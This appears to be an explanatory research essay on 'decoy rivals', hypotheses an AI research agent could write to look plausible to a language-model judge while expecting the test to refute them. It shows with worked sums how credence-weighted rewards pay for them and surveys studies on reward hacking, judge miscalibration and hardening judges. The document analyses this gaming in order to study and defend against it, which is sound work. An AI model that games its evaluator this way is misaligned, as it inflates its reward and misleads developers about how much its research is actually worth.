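# Decoy rivals: hypotheses written to look plausible to a judge and to fail the test

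## Why a reward for testing rival hypotheses needs a judge of plausibility

An AI research agent is a program, built around a language model, that proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and interprets the results. A decoy rival is an alternative hypothesis that looks plausible to the model scoring the agent's work but that the agent expects the experiment to refute. An agent could learn to write decoys if its developers reward it for testing rival hypotheses. No published study seems to have trained an agent on the full reward until decoys appeared, so the case for expecting them rests on a derivation and on experiments with similar set-ups.

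The agent proposes a favoured hypothesis, one or more rival hypotheses (other explanations of the same facts) and an experiment. Its reward is higher the better the experiment distinguishes the favoured hypothesis from the rivals. Suppose the agent wants to explain why many frogs in a group of ponds have deformed legs, and it favours run-off from nearby farms. Counting deformed frogs in one more pond would teach it little, since every explanation allows for deformed frogs. Comparing ponds near farms with ponds far from them would teach it more, because the explanations predict different results, so the reward pushes the agent towards that comparison.

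Working systems already divide the work in roughly this way. *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, from the British government's research funder ARIA, describes an AI scientist called Albert. One of its agents, the Theorist, proposes competing hypotheses, a Director chooses what to test next, and a Technician carries out the protocol.

### What an experiment is worth before anyone runs it

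Statisticians have a standard measure of how well an experiment separates hypotheses. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces it to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley, who proposed choosing the experiment with the largest expected gain in information. The measure starts from credences, meaning degrees of belief given as probabilities, and from Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. Someone who thinks two hypotheses equally likely has one bit of uncertainty; someone who is sure has none. In the form that Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give for it, expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the experiment:

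EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | y, x)]

Here θ stands for whichever hypothesis is true, x for the experiment and y for its result. E_y is an average over the possible results, each weighted by how probable the present credences make it. For two hypotheses with credences q and 1 − q, the entropy is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

For example, if the rival has a credence of 0.4 and the favoured hypothesis 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 bits. A test that points to the correct hypothesis 80% of the time will point to the rival with probability 0.44, which would raise the rival's credence to 0.73. It will point to the favoured hypothesis with probability 0.56, which would lower the rival's credence to 0.14. The average remaining entropy is 0.70 bits, so the test is expected to reduce entropy by 0.27 bits. A decisive test, which never errs, would reduce it by the full 0.97 bits.

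Expected gain is calculated before anyone knows the result, so luck does not affect it. A belief-shift reward instead measures how far the actual result moved someone's belief. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a language model to play Twenty Questions and compared expected gain with realised gain as the reward. Rewarding expected gain improved learning, plausibly because it averages out the luck of a particular answer.

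### Strawmen, and why credence removes the profit

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the hypotheses and their credences. Problems arise when the agent supplies the rivals itself and every rival counts equally.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) uses a measure of the second sort in a study where participants work out what switches a machine on. A test's score is the base-two logarithm of the ratio of hypotheses remaining before it to those remaining after it. This is sensible when the list of hypotheses is fixed. But if the frog agent writes its own list, it can add the rival hypothesis that tadpoles hatched under a full moon grow crooked legs. When the experiment refutes this rival, two hypotheses become one and the agent scores one bit. With seven such rivals, all refuted together, it scores three bits, even though it has learned nothing that anyone doubted.

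Strawman rivals are hypotheses that nobody finds plausible. Human researchers use them too. Andrew Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, called null-hypothesis significance testing a "parody of falsificationism", because researchers reject a strawman hypothesis and take the rejection as evidence for the one they prefer. He argued that the flaw lies in this reasoning, so replacing p-values with another statistic would not fix it. A commenter on the post replied that comparing several plausible models avoids the strawman problem.

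Expected information gain can do the reader's job automatically, provided the credences are sensible. Take the favoured hypothesis, one rival and a decisive test. The test is worth H(q), where q is the credence of the rival. A rival at 0.02 is worth 0.14 bits and a rival at 0.4 is worth 0.97 bits, about seven times as much for the same labour. Multiplying strawmen does not help either. If seven of them share that 0.02 equally, even an experiment that settles the matter completely is worth only about 0.20 bits, against the three bits that the agent gets by counting heads. (These figures are worked illustrations, not results from a study.)

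A developer could also leave out the entropy and multiply the reward for each refuted rival by that rival's credence, which would make the gap twentyfold. Both versions are credence-weighted rewards in a loose sense, because implausible rivals earn little and the agent does better to look for a serious competitor.

But the agent that collects the reward cannot set the credences, because it would call farm run-off and the full moon equally likely and still earn the full bit. The design therefore needs another model, usually a language model, to act as judge. The judge reads each rival and assigns it a credence, and the repair depends on that credence.

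### Where the number comes from

Some systems don't need a judge's opinion. Kriz and colleagues fixed the list of hypotheses in advance and gave each the same prior probability, so the model they trained could choose questions but not add rivals. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) uses a reward closer to the one discussed here. A language model, the Proposer, supplies both the candidate answers and the probability of each reply given each candidate, and the training reward for a question includes its expected information gain over those candidates.

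The agent in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) is even more like the research agent. When the current models of, say, a chemical reaction predict badly, a language model proposes new ones. The agent uses Bayes' rule to give each candidate a probability based on how well it accounts for the data so far, then looks for the experiment that would be most informative about which candidate is true. A silly rival fits the data badly, so its probability soon falls close to zero. This works because every candidate is an equation or a simulator that gives definite probabilities for the data. A hypothesis stated in words, such as "Run-off causes the deformities", doesn't give any until someone turns it into a model. Murphy's language model also isn't trained on the information gained, so training doesn't reward it for proposing decoys.

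The obvious way to judge the plausibility of a hypothesis written in plain words is to ask a language model for a probability. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* for biological hypotheses whose truth they could look up, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a given cell line. They showed the models up to 16 related results and asked how likely the hypothesis was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. But when the researchers scored the probabilities by their squared distance from the truth, neither model did better than a forecaster who always answers 50%.

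Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller model to state accurate probabilities and used it to choose experiments by expected information gain. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 when they asked a model to choose and 0.023 when they chose at random.

### AutoDiscovery: paying a search to change a model's mind

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is the fullest worked example of using a language model's belief as a reward. The system receives a dataset but no research question. Agents built on a language model propose an experiment, predict its outcome (the prediction is the hypothesis), write and run the analysis in Python, and review the results. The system then decides where to look next according to how much the results changed the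 language model's belief. This belief-shift reward doesn't set a favoured hypothesis against rivals, but the same method of measuring credence can be used in a reward that does.

Agarwal and colleagues ask the model many times whether the hypothesis is true or false and count the answers, instead of asking it for a probability. They took 30 samples from GPT-4o in the main experiments and 8 from the reasoning model o4-mini in a repeat. The counts define a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a proportion. If k of n answers are "true", the belief before the test is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b). The system then adds the experimental results to the prompt, asks n more times, and adds the new counts to the old ones.

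Suppose n = 10 and 8 of the 10 samples are "true" before the test, which gives Beta(9, 3) with a mean of 0.75. If none of the 10 samples after the test are "true", the distribution becomes Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41. The mean has crossed 0.5, the threshold Agarwal and colleagues use to count a surprise, so the search earns a point. If 4 of the later samples had been "true", the mean would have been 0.59 and the search would have earned nothing.

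The same arithmetic prevents strawmen from earning a reward. If 1 sample in 10 is "true" before the test and none are afterwards, the mean drops from 0.17 to 0.09 without crossing the threshold. The search can earn a point by refutation only if it finds a hypothesis that the model had rated above the threshold.

The model has already seen the evidence when it answers the second time, so Agarwal and colleagues tested whether they could skip adding the two sets of counts. GPT-4o first put 0.96 on the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. With the two sets of counts added together, the belief was 0.74.

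A February 2026 revision changed two parts of the method. True-or-false sampling exaggerates moderate beliefs, because a model that leans towards "true" will give that answer nearly every time, so the revision replaced it with five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true". It also replaced the all-or-nothing point with a reward that grows with the size of the shift, because the old rule discarded useful information from many hypotheses near the threshold.

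The points guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. Each node in the tree is a hypothesis the system has tested. At each step, the search favours branches that have produced many surprises per visit, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. The language model then writes a new hypothesis based on the results along the chosen branch, and the system tests it and passes the score back up the tree.

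Agarwal and colleagues ran this search on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than other ways of searching with the same reward, and did better on 17 of the 21 datasets. With o4-mini, it had no advantage over a simpler greedy search. People shared the model's surprise at 67% of the discoveries, compared with 21% when the search instead looked for hypotheses that the model rated as useful, which was the next best alternative. The raters were hired online and had master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects, but many were probably not specialists in the dataset they judged. Even so, a language model's belief seems to track educated opinion well enough to be of some use as a reward. An update in *AutoDS* (Majumder and Agarwal, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute has since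 made the system available to researchers as a hosted tool.

More of the surprises were shifts from belief to disbelief than the reverse, so much of the reward came from plausible claims that failed. The component that writes a new hypothesis also has information that the judge lacks, because it sees the earlier results on its branch, while the judge gives its prior belief from the statement of the hypothesis alone. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, later gave the judge the earlier results as well and found that 37.5% of the old surprises were spurious. This was not gaming, because nobody trained the language model on this reward and the search only chose which branches to extend. But training would give an agent an incentive to exploit the judge's missing information.

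### A decoy among the frogs

The deformed frogs are a real scientific problem, and they show how the gap could be used. A parasitic flatworm, *Ribeiroia*, is a serious candidate for the cause. Field and laboratory work cited in *Disease and the Extended Phenotype* shows that tadpoles exposed to it often develop with missing or extra limbs. A judge that knows this literature might well give the parasite a credence of 0.4 as the rival to farm run-off.

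Taylor, Skelly and colleagues (2005), in *Proximity to Pollution Sources and Risk of Amphibian Limb Malformation*, examined 5,264 young frogs from 42 Vermont wetlands and found no sign of the parasite in a subsample. Suppose an agent has seen the subsample results and a judge has not. The agent names the parasite as its rival hypothesis and proposes to dissect several hundred more frogs. By the judge's credence, this is an excellent experiment, worth 0.97 bits if the dissections settle the matter. The agent's own credence in the parasite is perhaps 0.02, so it expects to learn only about 0.14 bits. It dissects the frogs, finds no parasites and is rewarded for 0.97 bits.

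That is a decoy rival, a hypothesis that the judge finds plausible and its author expects the test to refute. (Taylor and colleagues did not do this; they checked for the parasite as part of a sound survey.) The wording of a hypothesis doesn't show whether it is a decoy. If an agent that had never seen the subsample proposed the same hypothesis about the same flatworm, it would be an honest rival and the dissections would be reasonable to do. The judge did end up with a truer belief, but as *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) notes, "Belief change alone is not necessarily progress." The agent could have produced the same change by mentioning the subsample, without dissecting any frogs.

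Credence weighting stops an agent from gaining reward with rivals that the judge finds absurd, but it does nothing about rivals that the judge overrates, and it rewards those more than strawmen. An agent in training could learn which rivals the judge overrates without seeing the judge's credences, because each reward carries some information about what the judge found plausible, and this information adds up over thousands of rounds. The outcome then depends on which rivals the agent writes once it has learned what the judge believes.

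## How the reward comes to pay for rivals that look likely and fail

In the frog example the judge gives the parasite a credence of 0.4, and the agent, which has seen the subsample, gives it 0.02. Call the judge's credence q and the agent's credence p. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that either the rival or the favoured hypothesis is true, that the test is decisive, and that the agent is better informed than the judge, so p is the right probability to use. The agent's expected earnings then depend on how the developer turns q into a reward. (These sums, too, are worked illustrations.)

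### Three ways to pay for the same rival

Under linear weighting, the agent receives a reward of q whenever the test refutes the rival, so it receives 0.4 if the parasite rival is refuted. The agent puts the probability of refutation at 1 − p, so its expected reward is q(1 − p), or 0.39. If the judge had also seen the subsample, the reward would have been about 0.02.

When the reward is expected information gain, it equals H(q), the entropy of the judge's credence q. In the earlier example, the reward is 0.97 bits, although the test is really worth only H(p), or 0.14 bits.

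A belief-shift reward waits for the result. In AutoDiscovery, Agarwal and colleagues measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the later belief and the earlier one. They apply it to Beta distributions, but it is simpler for a single probability. When a decisive test moves the judge from q to certainty, the divergence equals the surprise of the result: minus the base-two logarithm of the probability that the judge had given it. The judge thought the parasite would fail with probability 0.6, so a refutation pays −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. A confirmation would pay −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32 bits, but the agent expects one only 2% of the time. Its average payment is 0.75 bits, which is the sum of two parts:

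H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H(p) is the average surprise for someone who holds the right credence, p. KL(p‖q) is the extra average surprise for someone who holds q instead. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Here H(p) is 0.14 bits and KL(p‖q) is 0.61 bits, so most of the agent's reward comes from the judge's error.

| Payment rule | Agent's expected payment | Parasite (q = 0.4, p = 0.02) | Credence the agent wants from the judge |
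|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weighting | q(1 − p) | 0.39 | As near 1 as possible |
| Expected information gain | H(q) | 0.97 bits | 0.5 |
| Belief shift | H(p) + KL(p‖q) | 0.75 bits | As far from p as possible, so near 1 for a decoy |

Linear weighting encourages decoys most directly. The reward rises as the judge becomes more confident in the rival and as the rival becomes more certain to fail.

The belief-shift reward is less consistent. At a credence of 0.4, an honest rival with p = 0.4 earns 0.97 bits, more than the decoy's 0.75. Decoys pull ahead only once the judge thinks a rival more likely than not, but then there is no ceiling. If the agent could bring the judge to 0.9 on the parasite, it would expect 3.3 bits. With a judge whose credences are right, no rival can average more than one bit, so a developer who sees higher averages knows that the judge is often badly wrong about this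 agent's rivals. (The same rule also pays well for a true hypothesis that the judge thinks absurd, which the developer would presumably welcome.)

The formula for expected information gain does not include p, so a decoy and an honest rival with the same q receive the same reward, which is at most one bit each. The agent has a reason to prefer decoys because they are probably easier to produce. An honest rival at even odds is a real open question, and finding one takes knowledge of the field, whereas a decoy is a false hypothesis that only has to sound open. If the developer also rewards the agent when its favoured hypothesis survives, the decoy has a higher expected reward as well.

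### The condition under which decoys cannot pay

Decoys give the agent no advantage on average if the judge is calibrated on the rivals that this agent chooses to submit. For example, 40% of the submitted rivals to which the judge gives a credence of 40% must turn out true. On average p equals q, so the average reward is q(1 − q) under linear weighting and H(q) under the other two rules. All three rewards are highest at q = 0.5, where the rival has an even chance of being true, so the agent can do no better than look for open questions.

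A judge that is calibrated on rivals in general can still overrate the ones an agent submits. Suppose that 40% of all the possible rivals the judge would rate at 0.4 are true. An agent that knows some of these are false can submit only those. The judge's 0.4 is then too high for every rival it sees, although the judge hasn't changed.

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in the Funnel* that a calibrated score stays calibrated under this sort of selection if, among candidates with the same score, selection is unrelated to the outcome. This condition holds when the selector uses only the score or information the score already takes into account. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012) had explained the simpler case, selection by score alone, in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*. Calibration concerns the outcomes at each score, and selecting by score doesn't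 change those outcomes. The condition fails when the selector knows something more about the outcome, as the frog agent does.

The effect can be large even when nobody is trying to game the score. Somani and colleagues studied an advertising system in which a model scores each advert's relevance and filters then discard some adverts. The average calibration error rose from between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points before filtering to about 8 points afterwards. Nearly all of the increase came from differences among adverts with similar scores. In their simulations on public data from Criteo, an advertising company, a filter with the same information as the score opened an average gap of less than one point between scores and outcomes, while a filter with extra information opened a gap of about seven. On a second dataset the extra information made little difference, so the damage depends on how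 much that information reveals.

An agent can produce rivals that break this condition by keeping the highest-scoring of many drafts, by learning during training what the judge scores highly, or by using knowledge the judge lacks.

### Keeping the best of many drafts

Suppose an agent drafts 100 rivals, each deserving a credence of 0.02, and submits the one to which the judge assigns the highest credence. Suppose also that the judge makes random errors.

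The judge's errors are conveniently measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.02 becomes −3.89. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, and most drafts score between 0.01 and 0.05. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which raises the winning draft to −1.38, or a credence of about 0.20. With 1,000 drafts, the average maximum is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the winner scores about 0.34. A reward based on expected information gain would be 0.72 bits for the first winner and 0.93 for the second, although at the correct probability of 0.02 each would receive only 0.14.

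An agent can produce decoy rivals without intending to deceive. It only has to keep the drafts that score well, as a conscientious agent might, and the judge's mistakes can make a draft win even though it is no truer than the others.

The result depends heavily on the size of the errors, which nobody seems to have measured for research rivals. The best of 100 drafts scores 0.07 if the errors are half as large and 0.75 if they are twice as large. The calculation also assumes that the judge errs independently on each draft. If the drafts are rewordings of one hypothesis, the judge will tend to make the same mistake about all of them, so having more drafts helps less.

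Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates real differences in quality from luck. When a system keeps the best of several candidates, only the errors that differ between candidates inflate the winner's lead. Part of that lead is real if the candidates differ in quality; otherwise, all of it is luck.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four versions, tried them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With a set of 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on questions kept aside. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and the measured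 average was 9.1, though the prediction missed by several points on individual tasks. These errors came from having few test questions. A plausibility judge errs for other reasons, but selecting the highest scores favors overrated candidates in both cases.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that selecting by score alone does no harm, because that finding assumes a judge calibrated on the whole pool of drafts. A judge calibrated on this agent's pool would give every draft 0.02, since no draft merits more. A judge calibrated on a mixture of good and bad hypotheses from the literature would give this rival 0.2, because hypotheses in that mixture that look as plausible usually merit that score. Its score can't account for the fact that this rival is the one of a hundred poor drafts that happened to look best.

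### Goodhart's law and the judge's tastes

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version, quoted by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens, and decoys could arise through any of them:

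- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high measure also selects for errors in the measure. The lucky draft is an example.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to cases unlike those in which the measure was accurate. Training might lead the agent to write rivals of a kind that the judge has never met.
- In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure without changing the thing it stands for. The agent could give a poor rival a detailed mechanism and a few citations, which make it look likelier but no more true.
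- In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different goals takes advantage of the measure.

The adversarial kind includes the cobra effect. Officials in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An agent that writes rivals in order to refute them does much the same.

Training can produce decoys even if the agent never explicitly sorts through drafts. In reinforcement learning, giving a piece of text a high reward makes similar text more likely. After many rounds, the agent's first draft is already one the judge rates highly, so there are no discarded drafts to reveal the decoys to the developer.

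Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised for long enough against a reward model, a learned judge that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised the language model against the small reward models and checked the result with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

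They fitted a formula to the curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far the optimisation has gone. When the system picks the best of n answers, the true reward is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α reflects the early gains and β the later harm. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this form from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a formula with log d in place of the second d fitted better. They also point out that regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise would make the true reward rise more slowly than the measured one but never fall, so something else must have been happening too.

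If a plausibility judge behaves like a reward model, training on a credence-weighted reward would improve the rivals at first, as the agent stops writing strawmen, and produce decoys only later. A short trial could then look like a success. But the rise and fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes conditions under which quality keeps improving and others under which it falls from the start. An error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect which answer wins, so what matters is whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation encourages. (A constant error would still matter to the research agent's developer, because the payment depends on the credence itself and not only on the ranking.)

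In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a theoretical result that the greatest true gain from optimising against a judge grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, though a plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest judges. By the formula, the 500-fold increase in data across that range raises the achievable gain only about 1.4-fold. A developer who responds to decoys by collecting more labels of the same kind should therefore expect slow progress.

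A similar gap appears when the judge is a prompted language model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that, even without training, picking the judge's favourite of 16 pieces of code was enough to raise the judge's pass rate well above the rate on the unit tests.

### Knowing what the judge doesn't

An agent that runs experiments learns things that a judge reading one paragraph can't know, such as what the plotted data look like and which pilot runs failed. Calibration then fails even for a judge that reasons very well, because it hasn't seen this evidence. The spurious surprises that Agarwal and colleagues found in AutoDiscovery show how much room for error such a gap in information can leave.

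One objection is that the agent may not know much more than the judge. If both are the same language model and have read the same documents, p and q differ only by noise, and the agent has no private knowledge to exploit. Models also make mistakes at this kind of forecasting. Even the best one that Igoe and colleagues tested, which they had trained for the task, ranked a true hypothesis above a false one only about four times in five, so an agent that chose decoys by intuition would sometimes submit a rival that turned out to be true. Linear weighting would give no reward for those mistakes, but expected information gain would give the full reward.

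The objection holds if the agent relies on intuition, but not if it has data the judge lacks. In the frog example, the agent has an advantage because it has looked inside some frogs, not because its judgement is better. How much this route matters therefore depends largely on how much evidence only the agent can see, which could be a great deal in an automated laboratory.

### Wrong endings made to fool a model

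Researchers have deliberately produced something much like decoys. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), the test taker reads the beginning of a passage and picks the real ending from four options. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that another model had difficulty rejecting. According to one wrong ending, a driver should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

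Each round of adversarial filtering trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, to tell real endings from machine-written ones. New endings then replaced the wrong ones that BERT spotted easily, and the next round retrained it on a different split of the data. The rounds continued until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. On the finished test, people chose the real ending 95.6% of the time, and the large version of BERT chose it 47.3% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Other models of the time did worse than BERT, including some that had no part in the filtering, so rivals fitted to one judge's weaknesses may fool similar judges too.

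The contrast between people and models comes partly from the method, because crowd workers removed wrong endings that looked realistic. Before this clean-up, people scored only about 60% on the short endings taken from video captions, against 93.5% on the longer ones from how-to articles. So filtering against a model produced some endings that fooled people too, especially short ones with little room for a visible mistake. A rival hypothesis is often a single sentence, so it may fool people in the same way.

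Many of the wrong endings no longer seem plausible. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. It found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them. The researchers also removed the beginning of each passage, which should have made the questions unanswerable, but about 68% of the tested models' predictions stayed the same. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chose the right ending for about 92% of the questions with the beginning and 70% without it.

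A better judge, then, can recognize decoys made for a weaker one. But HellaSwag is a fixed set of questions, whereas an agent in training would keep writing new rivals for whatever judge it faced. Zellers and colleagues had already adapted to a better judge in this way when BERT reached 86% on the test that came before HellaSwag. They built HellaSwag with a better text generator and used BERT itself as the filter.

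### How accurate judges are before anyone optimises against them

All these routes are easier when the judge already makes many mistakes. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) mixed the hypothesis from each of 1,323 published papers in 12 disciplines with 15 incorrect alternatives. Given the background and the research question, GPT-5 ranked the published hypothesis first 16.6% of the time and in its top five 41.7% of the time. Guessing would give 6% and 31%. GPT-5 therefore ranked an incorrect alternative first for five papers out of six, and an agent that knew the alternative was false could have used it as a decoy.

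Rajwal and colleagues got better results when, instead of asking for an opinion, they ranked the candidates by the probability a smaller open model assigned to each hypothesis's text. This method picked the right hypothesis about 33% of the time on average. The best of 14 combinations of model and scoring method reached 53%, but they identified it only after seeing the results. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, so the method may partly reward good prose, which an agent could learn to produce. The study also tried only one prompt with GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so newer judges may do better.

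A judge's scores can also be fairly accurate overall but much less accurate among answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from a chatbot comparison site. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers. An agent that compares drafts for one research question relies on this weaker accuracy within a prompt. Choosing by GPT-5's score captured only 21% of the improvement available over a random choice, partly because it used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt often tied. When GPT-5 compared answers in pairs, it captured 61% of the available improvement, compared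 with 21% for separate scores on the same pairs.

The biological hypotheses that Igoe and colleagues used are closer to what a research agent would submit. The models' probabilities for these hypotheses were too low on average, but this doesn't protect against decoys, because the agent doesn't submit average rivals. Every model tested also changed its probabilities by more than the outcomes justified. In the worst case, a small model without special training, the changes were about eight times too large. An agent could exploit this by presenting a weak rival together with the one result that supports it.

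Open-ended research questions often have no known answer, so Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked the people who knew each problem best. Language models proposed hypotheses based on the questions in recent preprints, and 6,749 authors rated the hypotheses drawn from their own papers on several qualities, including how likely each was to be true. Three prompted judges then rated the same hypotheses. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' on any quality tested, even with web search.

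A judge trained on the authors' ratings did better. It agreed with the author about which of two ideas was more likely to be true 67% of the time in both biology and social science. Bao and colleagues found that reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed with one another on 61% of similar comparisons. But these ratings are opinions, not test results, and the authors rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable. A judge trained on the ratings may learn the same preference, and an agent could then raise a rival's credence by making it sound familiar.

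The prompted judges also gave most ideas similar marks, a little above the middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference. If a judge's credences bunch in the same way, expected information gain gives almost any rival nearly the full reward. Every rival with a credence between 0.3 and 0.7 receives at least 0.88 bits, so the agent could get too much reward without writing clever decoys.

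## First view: make the judge harder to fool

A decoy earns too much reward because the judge's credence in it is too high, so the most direct remedy is to keep the reward and improve the judge. Judges improve with each generation of language models, and a developer can swap in a better one without redesigning anything. Every caught decoy can become a training example for the next judge. The judge can still make mistakes, as long as they are rare enough that the agent earns more by looking for open questions than by looking for rivals the judge overrates.

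An imperfect judge is sometimes good enough. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports on 4-billion-parameter models that learned to explain the decisions of policies written as computer code, a task where a program can check every answer exactly. The researchers trained against each of seven flawed checks while still scoring the answers with the exact one. One of the flawed checks, a language-model judge, did no harm because its errors didn't change which answers ranked higher. But a credence-weighted reward needs more than a correct ranking.

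Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that newer judges fall for almost none of the known tricks. But they also found that blocking the flaw a model exploited most only delayed the exploitation and moved it to another flaw.

A bigger judge helps, up to a point. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with a judge's approval as the only reward. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters ended up accepting nearly all of their wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family did much better, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from about 20% to about 50%, and judges of similar size from two other families reached 76% and 89%. The wrong answers looked ordinary. In one, every step was correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

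Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, so a careful developer could do better by having the judge reason. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning judges resisted the simple gaming that ruined training against other judges. But models trained against the reasoning judges learned to write answers that also deceived stronger judges, including the one whose verdicts the researchers had treated as the gold standard.

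### Training the judge on attacks against it

Adversarial training speeds up the cycle of finding a flaw and fixing it, because a second model does the searching. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give a procedure that needs no human labels for the attacks:

1. Take two reward models, a target and a second one that differs from it, for instance because it saw the training data in another order.
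2. Train an attacker, itself a language model, to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores as low as possible.
3. Keep the attacks on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers. Pair each with a decent ordinary answer, and label the ordinary answer as the better one.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one.

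Write R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the second model's. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The weight λ is usually above 1, so that the attacker looks for answers the second model rates as very bad rather than slightly worse. The constant C makes the reward smaller in the second case than in the first, so an attack gets little reward unless it fools the target.

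At first, between 79% and 100% of the attacks succeeded against three leading reward models, according to human raters. After two rounds of retraining, the attacker stopped finding successful attacks. Language models trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual, using about three times as much compute. The best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that training goes wrong later.

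According to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), models trained against hardened reward models drift less from their starting point and write answers that a separate judge prefers. *HARVE* (2026) uses a few examples of gamed answers to find the directions in a reward model's internal representation that are associated with gaming, then removes their influence on the score without retraining the model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor to recognise gamed answers from the reward model's internal state. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress gaming in others. This transfer matters for decoys because nobody has a large collection of known ones to train on.

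For a plausibility judge, the attacker would write rivals that one judge rates high and another rates low. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss answers that every model overrates. The parasite in the frog example is such a case. Two judges with access to the same literature, but not to the agent's subsample, would both rate the parasite at around 0.4. The attacker would have no reason to propose it, and the retrained judge would be just as wrong about it as before.

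### Panels and cautious scores

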